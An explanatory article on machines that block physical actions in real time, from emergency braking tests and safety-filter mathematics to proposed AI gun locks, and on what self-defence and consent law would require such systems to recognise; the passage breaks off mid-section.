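# AI that blocks physical actions in real time: weapon locks, vehicle overrides, industrial shutdown systems and drone geofences

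## How a machine blocks a physical action

Some machines can block a physical action, which means stopping, changing or replacing it before it takes effect. A car brakes before it hits the vehicle ahead. A lift does not move while its doors are open, a chemical plant shuts down when the pressure in a vessel gets too high, and a drone stops at the edge of an airport. Inventors have also proposed guns that lock when the wrong person, or a person with the wrong purpose, pulls the trigger.

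Most blocking systems in service follow fixed rules written by engineers. They work best when a few measurements can show whether harm is coming. Interest in AI comes largely from cases where measurements can't settle this, such as whether a shot is murder or self-defence, or whether a cut is an assault or an operation. Automatic emergency braking is the most familiar blocking system and a good example of how the parts work. Honda began selling the first commercial version in Japan in 2003, according to *Progression of Automatic Emergency Braking Technology* (2024), a test report by the American motoring organisation AAA. By 2023, 89% of new vehicles sold had it.

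### One block, second by second

On a closed track in Shafter, California, AAA's engineers drove a 2024 Subaru Outback at 35 mph (56 km/h) towards a soft dummy car standing in its lane. The driver held the accelerator steady until the car gave a warning, then lifted off without touching the brake, which a force sensor on the pedal checked. In the fifth run, the warning came 161.6 feet from the dummy, when the time to collision (the time until impact at the car's current speed) was 3.16 seconds. The car then coasted for about 1.3 seconds, which gave the driver a chance to brake without help. With 95.7 feet and 1.90 seconds to collision left, the car applied its own brakes and stopped 6.5 feet short of the dummy.

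The time available for a block runs from the first usable sign of danger to the last moment at which blocking still helps. For a car, that last moment depends on stopping distance. The Outback's deceleration at this speed peaked at about 0.96 g, close to the acceleration of free fall. If it braked that hard from the start, it would need about 43 feet to stop, a distance it covers in about 0.8 seconds when not braking. After the warning, the car therefore had a little over two seconds in which to start braking and still avoid a collision, and more than half of that time passed before it braked.

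A system that brakes later can fail to prevent a collision. In the same test, a 2018 Nissan Rogue began braking an average of 56 feet from the dummy and hit it at about 25 mph in all five runs. The 2024 Rogue began braking at 92 feet and stopped in time in every run. It started braking roughly 0.7 seconds earlier than the 2018 model, though harder braking probably helped too.

### The parts, and where they sit

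The Outback's sensor is a pair of forward-facing cameras. Its monitor is a computer that triggers braking when certain risk parameters reach set values, and its actuator is the brakes. The fallback is what the system does instead of the blocked action. The Outback brakes to a halt, while a robot arm might hold still and an aircraft might pull up.

A system also needs a rule for who has override authority, meaning whether the human or the machine prevails when they disagree. The UN rule on emergency braking, as published on EUR-Lex, gives this authority to the driver, who can take back control at any time by a conscious action such as steering or flooring the accelerator. India's *AIS 185* (2026), which builds on the UN rule, has the same clause.

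In an ordinary control loop, a controller reads the machine's state, sends a command, and reads the state again after the machine has moved. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes blocking as an extra stage between the controller and the machine. This stage takes in the current state and the controller's command, then outputs the command that reaches the motors or brakes. It passes safe commands through unchanged and replaces unsafe ones with the fallback or, in subtler designs, with the nearest safe command. A monitor combined with this mechanism is called a safety filter, and with a good enough model of the machine, engineers can prove that the filter keeps the machine within set limits.

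The filter need not depend on the type of controller it guards. Hobbs and colleagues say that the controller can be a human pilot, complex software or a neural network. Experience with conventional blocking is relevant to AI mainly because an engineer can put a rule-based filter over an AI system that nobody knows how to verify. This no longer avoids the verification problem if the monitor itself is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data.

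Designers must also decide when a block ends. An unlatched filter returns control as soon as the state is safe again, while a latched one keeps control until a release condition is met, such as a human operator's approval. The simplest block is an interlock, which needs no prediction. It is a rule that two states must never occur together, such as a lift moving while its door is open.

### Warning, blocking and overruling

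A warning leaves the action to the human. NHTSA's regulation *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* requires automatic emergency braking on most new light vehicles in the United States from September 2029, and it distinguishes warning from braking. Forward collision warning alerts the driver but does not brake. Automatic braking acts if the driver has not braked, and brake support adds force if the driver has braked too gently.

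A car's collision warning and its braking can respond to different things. In *Assessing the Effect of Test Target Offset on Forward Collision Warning*, Snyder, Forkenbrock and colleagues (2025) drove three cars at a dummy vehicle placed either straight ahead or slightly to one side. With cruise control off, the offset did not change when the warnings came, but it did change when braking began, and differently in each car.

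Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, put the choice between warning and acting into probabilities. Suppose the car ahead brakes hard and the driver does nothing. If errors in the two detections are independent, then

P(warning prevents the crash) = P(danger detected) × P(driver's inaction detected) × P(driver responds to the warning).

Automatic braking removes the last factor. With invented values of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.70, the warning succeeds 66% of the time and the braking 94%. On this measure, braking can never do worse than a warning. But its mistakes are more dangerous, because false braking on a clear road risks a collision from behind, whereas a false warning annoys the driver. The computer can reduce false blocks by collecting data for longer before it assesses the danger, but this leaves less time to act, which affects warnings most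 because people need time to react. In the 2024 Rogue at 25 and 35 mph, the warning and the braking came almost together, which AAA judged too late for the driver to do anything. A proposed amendment to the UN rule, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026), would require the warning at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking, or at the start of braking if there is too little time.

People's acceptance of an intervention also depends on whether the machine supplies an action they left out or forbids one they chose. Inagaki and Sheridan report driving-simulator experiments in which drivers readily accepted automatic braking after they had failed to brake. The same drivers did not fully accept a system that stopped them from changing lanes into the path of a faster car, even though it prevented more crashes than a warning did and the simulated computer never made an error. Drivers could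 not override that system, a design Inagaki and Sheridan call hard protection. Under soft protection, the steering wheel stiffens but a determined driver can still turn it. Gun locks and drone geofences also forbid a chosen action, so their makers should probably expect similar reluctance from users.

The UN clause gives drivers the right to override the system, but that right may be of little use in an emergency. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, pointed out that emergency braking is over within a few seconds. In that time a driver would have to notice the braking, judge it wrong, decide to intervene and do so. Most drivers could override the braking only by reflex.

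Blocking an action also differs from deciding what to do. A driver or planning software chooses the goal and the route, and the filter only blocks individual commands. An AI model that declines an instruction does so at the planning stage. If the model accepts a plan that turns out badly, a later filter may still have to stop the resulting commands.

### Physical state, purpose and permission

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) defines physical safety as avoiding an unsafe set of physical states. A collision course and excess pressure in a vessel are such states, and because instruments measure the relevant quantities, engineers can set limits in advance. The paper uses "semantic safety" for safety that depends on what things mean. For example, a robot may hand over blueberries, but not uncut ones to a one-year-old. It may turn off a building's electricity,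 but only during scheduled maintenance. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) also states that the same action can be safe in one context and unsafe in another.

The hardest cases depend on purpose or permission. A shot at an attacker and a shot at a victim can involve the same grip, aim and trigger pressure. An incision is surgery if the patient has agreed to it. A drone's coordinates show that it is over a closed site, but not whether the owner asked for a survey.

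Sinha and colleagues write that such hazards are hard to handle with the usual methods because nobody has a good way to describe context as a set of measurable states, the list of possible rules is endless, and the harm may follow long after the act. They also note that there is no sharp boundary between physical and semantic safety. When a decision depends on purpose or permission, sensors can't detect the deciding fact, which is in someone's mind, a signed form or an earlier conversation. The law then applies its own tests of self-defence and consent to that fact.

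Psychologists disagree about how much a person's movements reveal their intentions. Sceptics hold that the same movement can serve different intentions, as when Ludwig Wittgenstein picked up a poker while arguing with Karl Popper in 1946, either as a threat or for emphasis. *The visible face of intention* (Ansuini, Cavallo and colleagues, 2014) discusses this example and cites experiments that challenge the sceptics. In these experiments, people who grasped a bottle to pour from it extended their middle and ring fingers more than when they meant to throw, pass or move it. Observers who saw only three points of light, on the wrist, thumb and index finger, could still tell social from individual intentions.

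People seem less able to read intentions from movement when they see a fuller scene. In *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics*, Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius (2021) showed thirty adults natural scenes of people grasping an object either to drink or to put it down, and found only "anecdotal" evidence that viewers could tell the two intentions apart. *Kinematic priming of action predictions* reports that untrained observers can read some, but not all, of the information in a movement about the next action. A trained model might extract more. But these tasks involved a few harmless options, unlike a struggle over a gun, and a surgeon's hand movements don't reveal whether the patient consented.

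Engineers often use advance authorisation, in which someone gives permission beforehand through a key, a mode, a permit or an unlock code. The machine can then check that permission in milliseconds and does not need to infer the person's purpose. However, the permission may be out of date or in the wrong hands by the time of the act.

### Four outcomes and a threshold

Every decision to block or to let pass ends in one of four ways.

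| | The action would have done harm | The action was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine blocks** | Right block: the car stops short of a stationary vehicle | False block: the car brakes hard on a clear road |
| **Machine lets it pass** | Missed harm: the car drives into the vehicle | Right pass: the car drives on |

AAA's tests at 55 mph included clear failures to block. In two runs, the 2024 Rogue neither warned the driver nor braked, and the driver had to swerve. AAA then stopped the trials.

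How sure must a machine be before it blocks? Let *p* be the probability that the action, if it goes ahead, does harm. Let C_false be the cost of a false block and C_miss the cost of a missed harm, and count the two right outcomes as free. Blocking then costs (1 − *p*) × C_false on average, and letting the action pass costs *p* × C_miss. Blocking is the cheaper course when *p* × C_miss is greater than (1 − *p*) × C_false, which rearranges to

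*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If reopening a lift door when nobody is there has an illustrative weight of 1, and closing it on a person has a weight of 999, the door should reopen whenever the chance that someone is in the way exceeds 1 in 1,000. With a gun lock, either error can lead to a death, because the lock may fail an owner under attack or permit a murder. If both errors have a weight of 100, the threshold is one half, and the lock should hold only when harm is more likely than not. Hobbs and colleagues draw a similar contrast between lifts, where designers tolerate false blocks, and the ground-avoidance system of a fighter jet, where they keep them very rare.

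The threshold depends only on how bad a missed block is relative to a needless one, which is a value judgement that people differ over. Inagaki and Sheridan doubt that any single alarm threshold could satisfy drivers of different skill and nerve. The formula assumes that a block removes the harm entirely. Where braking would only slow the impact, C_miss should count only the harm that braking prevents, which raises the threshold.

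### Why rare harms make most blocks false

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a machine's monitor checks 100,000 actions, 10 of which would do harm. It flags 99% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones, so the machine makes about 10 correct blocks and about 1,000 false ones. Although the monitor is 99% accurate, about 99 of every 100 blocks are false because harmless actions are so much more common.

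After a flag, the probability of harm is about 1%. That exceeds the lift door's threshold of about 0.1%, so the door should reopen. The gun's threshold is about 50%, so its lock should never act on such a monitor alone. For half of the lock's blocks to be right, the rate of wrong flags would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

Designers can improve these odds by letting the monitor act only where harm is less rare. The UN braking rule on EUR-Lex, for example, allows the system to operate only where braking will avoid an accident or make it less severe, and forbids it to act in normal driving. Waiting also helps when the hazard is a collision, because the driver has less chance of steering clear as the gap closes, so *p* approaches 1. Waiting may not help when the monitor must judge a person's purpose, because the last tenth of a second before a shot may carry no more evidence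 of why the person is shooting than the tenth before it.

### Fixed rules and learned components

Most systems in service compare a measurement with a limit, such as a time to collision, a pressure or a line on a map, without calculating *p*. The designers' judgment of the consequences is implicit in where they set the limit.

Machine learning has been added mainly to the sensing stage. Trained image models classify objects in camera images as cars, cyclists or pedestrians. AAA expects machine learning to improve this classification in emergency braking systems and to let them tailor their response to the situation. Driver-monitoring cameras commonly use trained models to classify gaze and drowsiness. In both uses, a fixed rule can still determine whether the system acts.

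Robots make more use of learned models. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) surveys robots in which language models choose among the robot's skills and other learned models turn images and instructions directly into movements, alongside conventional controllers. Safety filters have also begun to use learned models, so far in research systems. According to *From Words to Safety* (2025), most existing methods enforce predefined constraints, mainly to prevent collisions. The system in that paper uses ready-made templates to turn an instruction in everyday language into constraints, and vision models to find the objects concerned. A filter then enforces the constraints while changing the robot's commands as little as possible. The system in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) needs no such instruction and infers the limits from camera images while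 the robot moves.

A learned monitor in the Outback would have the same 43 feet of stopping distance and the same tradeoff between the two errors. But AAA's results for rule-triggered braking in front of a dummy car don't indicate how often a trained model would misjudge a scene unlike its training data.

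## What self-defence and consent require a machine to recognise

Courts usually decide whether violence was self-defence months later, using witnesses, recordings and the defendant's account. A machine that blocks a shot or a car has to decide before the harm, often within seconds and without hearing from anyone. People defending themselves also have to act before the harm. Alexander (2011), in *Self-Defense*, pointed out that self-defence is pre-emptive in this way, yet almost none of the large literature on it addresses how probable the attack must be. The law therefore gives a machine things to check, but no threshold for how probable an attack must be before the machine should let a defender act.

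### The elements of self-defence

New York law allows people to use force when they reasonably believe they need it to defend themselves or someone else against unlawful force that is under way or imminent (New York State Senate, *Justification; use of physical force in defense of a person*). In England, section 76 of the *Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008* clarifies an older common-law defence with much the same elements.

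Self-defence requires the threat to be unlawful. A man who seizes another by the arm may be a robber or a plain-clothes police officer making an arrest. A camera can record the grip, but the officer's authority comes from a warrant or from something the other man did earlier.

Imminence is the easiest element of self-defence for a machine to measure, because sensors can detect distance, closing speed and a raised weapon. But it also depends on what the attacker means to do next. *PROSE* (2026), a paper on language models that predict court judgments, requires the unlawful attack to be ongoing when the defender acts, and does not let a later event justify an earlier crime. Some lawyers would drop the imminence requirement. *Self-Defense Without Imminence* (2019) argues that if force is the only way to stop an attack, it should not matter that the attack is still some way off. A kidnapper's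 captive, for example, may have her only chance to use force while he sleeps. Dropping imminence would make a machine's task harder, because it would remove the element that sensors measure best, and the machine would have to predict what the sleeping kidnapper will do later.

Whether force is necessary depends on what else the defender could do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes a victim who can either kill her attacker, with a 90% chance of surviving, or break his arm, with a 10% chance. Killing seems necessary in that case, but perhaps not if breaking his arm gave her a 70% chance. Only options the defender actually has count, which rules out a harmless karate blow if she doesn't know karate, or a trapdoor she has no evidence of. A machine would have to know her skills and what she has noticed, then estimate each option's chance of success.

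Laws also differ on whether people must retreat before using force in self-defence. In New York, people may not use deadly force if they know they can retreat in complete safety, although this duty does not apply at home unless they started the fight. In England, the chance to retreat is only one factor in deciding whether the force was reasonable, so the same killing could be lawful in England and a crime in New York.

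A block can change what force is necessary. If a device disables a defender's Taser and leaves her only a gun, killing the attacker may become the least harmful way she can defend herself. Philosophers already disagree about whether a defender who destroys his own Taser may then shoot.

Proportionality limits defensive force to what the threat warrants. New York generally allows deadly force only against deadly threats and certain serious crimes, such as robbery and kidnapping. English law rules out disproportionate force, but when a householder faces a trespasser, it automatically rules out only grossly disproportionate force. A sensor may detect weapons and bystanders, but it can't measure how far the attacker intends to go. The machine also has to tell attackers from bystanders, because most philosophers think harming a bystander needs a much stronger justification.

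A claim of self-defence also depends on who began the fight. In New York, the initial aggressor loses the defence unless he withdraws, makes this clear to the other person and still comes under attack. Someone who provoked the other person in order to injure somebody also loses it. A device that switches on when its owner draws a gun will have no record of how the fight began, and even continuous recording will not capture why someone delivered an insult.

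Both jurisdictions let people defend others, but a rescuer who arrives halfway through a fight may mistake the victim for the attacker. Several philosophers hold that a rescuer may not use force on behalf of a victim who validly refuses help, which would make the rescuer's justification depend partly on the victim's consent.

### What the defender believed and what was true

English courts judge force by the circumstances as the defender genuinely believed them to be, even if the belief was mistaken and unreasonable, unless the mistake came from voluntary intoxication. New York law requires the belief to be reasonable. In both places, the verdict depends on what the defender believed.

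A machine meant to prevent harm may not need to apply that test, however, because courts use it to decide whether to blame the shooter, and the machine has to protect whoever is in front of the gun. In a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a homeowner hears that a murderer has escaped from a nearby prison. The murderer's innocent identical twin, whose car has broken down outside, rings her doorbell to ask for a phone, and she takes aim at him. If she fired, a court might well acquit her. But the twin has done nothing to lose his right not to be shot, and on one prominent view he or a passer-by may use force to stop her. A lock that could identify him should therefore block the shot, even though firing might have been lawful.

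This replaces the defender's belief with the attacker's real intentions, which are no easier to detect. A camera would mistake the twin for the murderer just as she did. A machine can prevent a tragic mistake if it has information the defender lacks, for example that the attacker's gun is a replica, but it can also overrule a defender who has more information, for example because only the defender heard the threat.

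English law also accepts that a defender under pressure may be unable to "weigh to a nicety" how much force is needed. If a defender did only what they honestly and instinctively thought necessary, the law treats that as strong evidence that the force was reasonable. A lock that enforced exact proportionality would hold defenders to a stricter standard than a court does.

### Hostile act and hostile intent

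US troops have similar tests for self-defence. Their standing rules of engagement, last updated in 2005 according to Just Security and released with redactions by the Department of Defense (2023), allow them to defend themselves against a hostile act (an attack or other use of force) or demonstrated hostile intent (a threat of imminent force). "Imminent" need not mean immediate, and no list of actions defines hostile intent in every case. Before firing on an aircraft in self-defence, commanders should consider whether it is lost, in distress, hijacked or carrying a defector.

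Gaston's *When Looks Could Kill* (2017) used more than 75 interviews to compare how American, British, French and German forces applied such rules in Afghanistan. A French commander described a shepherd on his phone, plainly reporting the position of a convoy as it left base. The commander would not have ordered his men to shoot, but he thought many other international forces would have. A former senior US commander said that a woman who shone a light on soldiers breaking into her home at night had shown hostile intent by lighting them up for the enemy. *Tackling Tough Choices* (2016), by the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, criticised the American rule as too subjective and its definition of "imminent" as too broad.

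This disagreement would carry over into a learned monitor. Someone has to label the shepherd as a threat or a bystander in the training data, and allied officers would disagree about which label to use.

### The elements of consent

Consent counts only if the person has the capacity to decide. In England and Wales, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, this depends on whether someone can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision, and it is assessed for a particular decision at a particular time. Patients also need information, and since the UK Supreme Court decided Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board in 2015, doctors have had to take reasonable care to make them aware of a treatment's material risks. The choice must also be voluntary, which a signature alone cannot show, because a relative may have threatened the person who signed.

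Machines are better able to check the scope of consent and respond when it is withdrawn. If a patient has agreed to surgery on her left knee, a surgical robot could compare the position of its blade with the site on the consent form. A machine can also let people change their minds partway through if its designers provide a stop button or an agreed word. But it may not recognise that someone who has frozen in fear no longer agrees, and a patient under anaesthetic can't withdraw consent at all.

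Some acts remain crimes whatever the parties agree. In R v Brown (1993) the House of Lords held, by three to two, that consent was no defence to injuries that adults inflicted on each other in sadomasochistic sex, but left exceptions for surgery and properly conducted sport. New York denies the defence of justification where the force comes from a "combat by agreement" that the law has not authorised, so two men who arrange a fight outside a bar there can't rely on self-defence. A machine might see much the same punches in a licensed boxing match, though it could check for a licence.

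People can accept a risk to themselves but not on a stranger's behalf. A racing driver may drive on a closed circuit in ways that would be criminal on a street with pedestrians. Machines can often detect whether someone else is within reach of the harm, but not whether that person has agreed to the risk.

| Element | What a machine would need to know | What sensors could show at the time | What they would miss, and where it lies |
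|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-defence** | | | |
| Unlawful threat | Whether the other person has a right to use force | A blow, a weapon, a uniform | Legal authority (past events, records) |
| Imminence | Whether an attack is about to start | Distance, speed, a raised weapon | The next move (attacker's mind) |
| Necessity | The other options and their odds | Exits and obstacles | Skills and knowledge (defender's past and mind) |
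| Proportionality | The harm threatened and the harm used | Weapons, bystanders | How far the attacker will go (attacker's mind) |
| Belief | What the defender thinks is happening | Perhaps a shout | Nearly everything (defender's mind) |
| Who began it | How the quarrel developed | Only what the device recorded | Earlier events (past); the reason for a provocation (mind) |
| Defence of others | Who is the victim | Positions and blows | How the fight began (past); whether the victim wants help (mind) |
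| **Consent** | | | |
| Capacity | Whether the person can make this decision | Signs of drowsiness or drunkenness | Understanding (mind) |
| Information | What the person knew | A form or recording | Conversations (past); understanding (mind) |
| Voluntariness | Whether the choice was free | Open threats | Earlier pressure (past); fear (mind) |
| Scope | Which acts the agreement covers | The place and type of act | Unwritten limits (past) |
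| Withdrawal | Whether the agreement still stands | A stop signal, resistance | A silent change of mind |
| Acts beyond consent | Whether the law accepts consent to this act | The type of act, some injuries | Purpose (mind); a licence (records) |
| Risk to others | Who else could get hurt | People within reach | Whether they agreed (past) |

### The same acceleration, two verdicts

Suppose a car accelerates from rest at 3 m/s² towards a man on foot six metres away, reaching him two seconds later at about 22 km/h. In one version, the driver has been waiting there to kill him. In the other, the man has just pointed a gun at the driver, said that he will shoot her, and put the gun in his coat pocket for a moment. He is standing in her only way out. The car's motion, the pressure on the pedal and the man's posture are the same in both versions.

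The first driver is attempting murder. The second may well have a defence in both England and New York, because she believes he is about to use deadly force, she can't retreat safely and the car is her only means of escape. The cases differ in a threat made half a minute earlier and in the intentions of two people. A microphone in the cabin might have picked up the threat, but the forward camera shows the same scene in both cases.

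An emergency braking system that reacted to pedestrians at this speed would brake both cars, but under the UN rule either driver could override it by flooring the accelerator. This override means the car doesn't have to identify who is in the right, but it also can't stop a determined attacker.

Gaston reports a similar problem at military checkpoints, where a soldier judges the car. A US commander described cases in which soldiers used deadly force against a speeding car, then found that it was taking a pregnant woman to hospital. In his view, the soldiers had followed their rules and the Afghans had done nothing wrong. A system relying on a camera on the rifle would probably have made the same mistake.

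### Judging the justification on the spot

The most ambitious design tries to decide whether the act is justified. In *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) propose an AI that locks a gun when firing it would be unethical. It decides using explicit logic, without a learned component. They state that the AI must be able to come to know the human's intentions. In their simulation, once the AI has proved that a killing is impermissible, the gun stays locked unless the AI can also prove that an exception applies.

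A weapon lock that requires proof of self-defence before a gun can fire needs facts, many of which are missing on the spot. Without that proof, the lock blocks the shot. The burden is reversed in criminal courts in England and New York, where the prosecution must disprove self-defence once the defendant has properly raised it. The lock would therefore stop a defender from firing if their justification was real but hard to prove.

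More evidence would help the AI judge some cases. Bringsjord and colleagues argue that the AI need not be inside the gun and could draw on sensors across a city. These sensors might reveal a gunman driving to a shop with a rifle and a large amount of ammunition. They would help much less with a struggle in a bedroom, and they would also monitor everyone else. Engineers could also reverse the default, so that the gun fires unless the AI can prove the shot is unjustified, but then an attacker could fire whenever the AI was unsure.

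Better evidence would still need interpreting. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) studies language models that predict verdicts from written case files and tend to favour guilt. In one example, the defendant overpowered a man who had started a lethal armed attack, then held him down while waiting for police, who were slow to arrive. The model recognised self-defence only after a second AI agent, acting as defence lawyer, rearranged the same facts to stress that the man was still struggling and threatening to kill. The tests included small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the strongest models of 2026 may do better. But a gun lock would have to work out the facts from sensor data, with little time to weigh competing arguments about them.

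### Blocking only what nothing could justify

A narrower lock would avoid most of these judgements. In Verfassungsblog's *Should Guns Be Able to Say No?* (2026), Zaid Al-Ali proposes guns that won't fire at "blatantly illegal" targets. In his example, a soldier panics and tries to fire at a shadow, but the trigger locks because the gun has recognised a child. The gun would almost certainly need a learned component to classify images, but it would not have to assess necessity or anyone's intentions.

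Few targets are illegal to shoot in all circumstances. School shooters are often pupils, so a gun that never fired at a child could leave a police officer unable to shoot the attacker. A camera can classify a target, but the justification for shooting usually depends on what the target is doing.

Al-Ali accepts that such guns would sometimes misclassify people and argues that policymakers should judge them by the total harm they prevent. This is reasonable if justified shots at the protected group are very rare, and designers could exempt the police. But nobody has measured how much harm such a lock would prevent overall. Al-Ali also cites automatic emergency braking as a precedent for limiting human choice, but drivers can override the braking, and his proposed lock would be of little use if shooters could override it.

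His example of medical gas fittings is better. Regulators require oxygen connectors that do not fit the fittings for other gases, and a patient who needs oxygen is never better off with carbon dioxide. Where engineers can find an act that is wrong for every purpose, they can block it without AI.

### Getting permission in advance

Advance authorisation lets people decide when they have time to think. Under the American rules of engagement, for example, once the proper authority has declared a force hostile, troops may attack it without first observing a hostile act or hostile intent. A machine that checks authorisation by key or code needs no learned component, but one that recognises a face usually does.

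Authorisation in advance works well for many kinds of consent, since a patient normally agrees before the operation. It works less well for self-defence, because nobody knows in advance when an attack will come. A gun owner can register as an authorised user, but registration doesn't check whether a particular shot is lawful. The gun will still fire if the owner uses it to commit murder, and it will stay locked if a friend picks it up to save the owner's life, although the law would allow the friend to shoot.

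Supporters can reply that the lock only has to recognise its owner, and that this reliably keeps a gun from thieves and small children. The owner still decides whether a shot is justified, and a court can judge that decision afterwards. Engineers can test whether a lock recognises its owner, but they have no agreed set of correct answers for testing whether it recognises self-defence. Permission can still go out of date, so industrial permits and bypass keys need time limits and checks.

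### Who answers when a false block leaves a defender helpless

A lock might wrongly stop a gun's owner from firing at an attacker, who then injures the owner. The attacker is responsible for the attack, but it is unclear who, if anyone, is responsible for the lock's error. Guns that judge their users' reasons for firing are still only proposals, so courts have not ruled on such a case.

Criminal law is poorly suited to false blocks. *Warfare* (2026), which discusses autonomous weapons, sets out the argument that a machine has no mens rea, the guilty mind that most serious crimes require. It suggests the human who chose to use the weapon may be a better candidate for blame. After a false block, however, that person is often the victim.

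The owner could sue the manufacturer for selling a defective product. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. But the owner would have to show that the shot would have prevented the injury. The manufacturer could argue that making the lock open more readily for defenders would also make it open more readily for murderers. The court would then have to decide what error rate makes a lock defective.

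If the law required the lock, the claim could be harder still. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 gives manufacturers a defence when a defect results from complying with a legal requirement. Al-Ali suggests that legislators might eventually make target-limiting technology compulsory. If they did, an injured owner might be able to sue only the state.

An American mandate would also face a constitutional challenge. In District of Columbia v. Heller (2008), the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring guns at home to be kept disassembled or trigger-locked, because it made them unusable for self-defence. A lock designed to open for defenders is different, and the Court has not said how often such a lock could wrongly block them without violating the Second Amendment. Compensation from the government is also uncertain. In DeShaney v. Winnebago County (1989), the Court held that the Constitution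 generally gives people no right to state protection from private violence, and federal appeals courts disagree about an exception for dangers the state created.

The moral weight of a false block also affects where designers should set the threshold. A lock that misses a murder allows a harm, while one that wrongly disarms a defender prevents her from stopping a harm. Many philosophers who don't judge acts by outcomes alone think this difference matters, and some would probably consider the false block worse. If a false block counted twice as heavily as a missed harm, the lock should hold only when the probability of harm exceeded two thirds, rather than the one half that equal weighting would give.

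## What proof and testing can show before deployment

Engineers can check a blocking system in two ways before deployment. They can prove that a filter keeps the machine within set limits as long as certain assumptions hold, or run many trials to estimate how often it fails. Proof suits harms that can be defined by quantities such as distance, speed and pressure. Trials can catch problems that a proof leaves out, such as a dirty camera, but confirming that failures are very rare takes an impractical number of trials. Most filters with a proof contain no learned component.

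### When a machine can still stop

Hobbs and colleagues call the command that enters a safety filter the "desired input" and the command that reaches the machine the "actual input". The filter should change the command only as much as safety requires.

To define "safe", they distinguish two sets of states. For a car driving towards a wall, a state is a combination of distance and speed. The constraint set contains every state in which the car has not hit the wall. A car two feet from the wall at 100 mph is still in this set, although a crash is now certain. The safe set contains only states from which the car can still stop. If *d* is the distance to the wall, *v* the speed and *a* the strongest deceleration the brakes can produce, the car is in the safe set when

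*d* ≥ *v*² / (2*a*).

At 10 m/s (36 km/h) with 5 m/s² of braking, the car needs 10 metres.

Engineers then try to prove forward invariance, meaning that a machine starting in the safe set never leaves it. The safe set depends on the brakes as well as the wall, so worn brakes shrink it.

More complicated machines rarely have a one-line formula like the car's. As Gao and colleagues note, the amount of computation needed to find a safe set on a grid grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. With 100 grid points per quantity, a car described by two quantities needs 10,000 points, while an aircraft described by twelve needs 10²⁴.

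Engineers can avoid this by simulating the fallback while the machine is running. Before passing a command, the filter computes what would happen if the fallback took over straight afterwards. The command is safe if the simulated machine stays within its limits and reaches a state in which it can remain indefinitely, such as a parked car or an aeroplane circling at a safe height. A few seconds of simulation can then support a guarantee with no time limit. The computer checks only a finite number of moments, so the machine could break a limit between two of them. Designers can close this small gap by using shorter time steps or adding an extra margin.

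### Switching to a verified backup

The Simplex architecture pairs the main controller, which may be unverified, with a simpler backup controller that engineers trust. At each step, the filter does the following:

1. It reads the machine's state and the desired input.
2. It predicts the next state if the desired input goes through.
3. If that state is in the safe set, it passes the desired input.
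4. If not, it sends the backup controller's command instead.

Suppose the filter runs every 0.1 seconds and the car is travelling at 10 m/s. At 11.5 metres from the wall, holding speed would leave 10.5 metres, enough to stop, so the filter passes the driver's command. At the next step, holding speed would leave only 9.5 metres, so the filter brakes.

The proof is short. The car starts in the safe set, and the filter passes a command only if the next state is also in the set. From anywhere in the set, the backup keeps the car inside it. So the car can't leave the set, whatever a driver or an AI model commands. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this proof gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat it when they change that controller. This is a large advantage when the controller is an AI model, because developers often retrain these models.

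The drawback of switching is that it's abrupt. The car goes from no braking to full braking, and near the edge of the safe set, control can flip rapidly between the driver and the backup. This flipping, which engineers call chatter, can wear out the machinery.

### Making the smallest safe correction

A control barrier function allows a gentler response. It is a function *h* of the machine's state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the car, *h* can be the spare distance, *d* − *v*²/(2*a*). The filter limits how fast *h* may shrink and tightens the limit as *h* approaches zero, so *h* never becomes negative.

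For a machine whose state *x* changes at the rate *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *u* is the command, the filter repeatedly solves this problem:

choose *u* to minimise ‖*u* − *u*_desired‖²

subject to ∇*h*(*x*) · [*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*] ≥ −α(*h*(*x*)).

The first line keeps the actual input close to the desired one. The left-hand side of the second line is the rate at which *h* changes. The function α is zero when *h* is zero and rises with *h*, so the machine may move quickly toward the edge while it is far away but may not cross it.

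For the car, let *u* be its forward acceleration and let α(*h*) = *kh*, where *k* is a number that the designer chooses. The constraint then becomes

*u* ≤ *a*(*kh*/*v* − 1).

If the driver asks for less acceleration than this limit, the filter changes nothing. If the driver asks for more, the filter substitutes the limit. At 10 m/s, the two designs respond as follows:

| Distance to wall | Simplex | Barrier function, *k* = 1 per second | Barrier function, *k* = 2 per second |
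|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | Passes any command | Forbids speeding up | Allows acceleration up to 5 m/s² |
| 15 m | Passes any command | Brakes at 2.5 m/s² or more | Forbids speeding up |
| 12 m | Passes any command | Brakes at 4 m/s² or more | Brakes at 3 m/s² or more |
| 10 m | Brakes at 5 m/s² | Brakes at 5 m/s² | Brakes at 5 m/s² |

A small *k* makes braking smoother, but the filter starts intervening when the car is still far from danger. A large *k* delays the intervention, so more of the braking happens close to the danger.

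Full braking satisfies the constraint everywhere in the car's safe set, so a permitted command always exists. Engineers must prove this separately for each machine, because a filter that finds no permitted command has nothing safe to send.

### How delay brings blocks forward

So far the brakes have acted at once. If *t* seconds pass before they act, the stopping distance becomes

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

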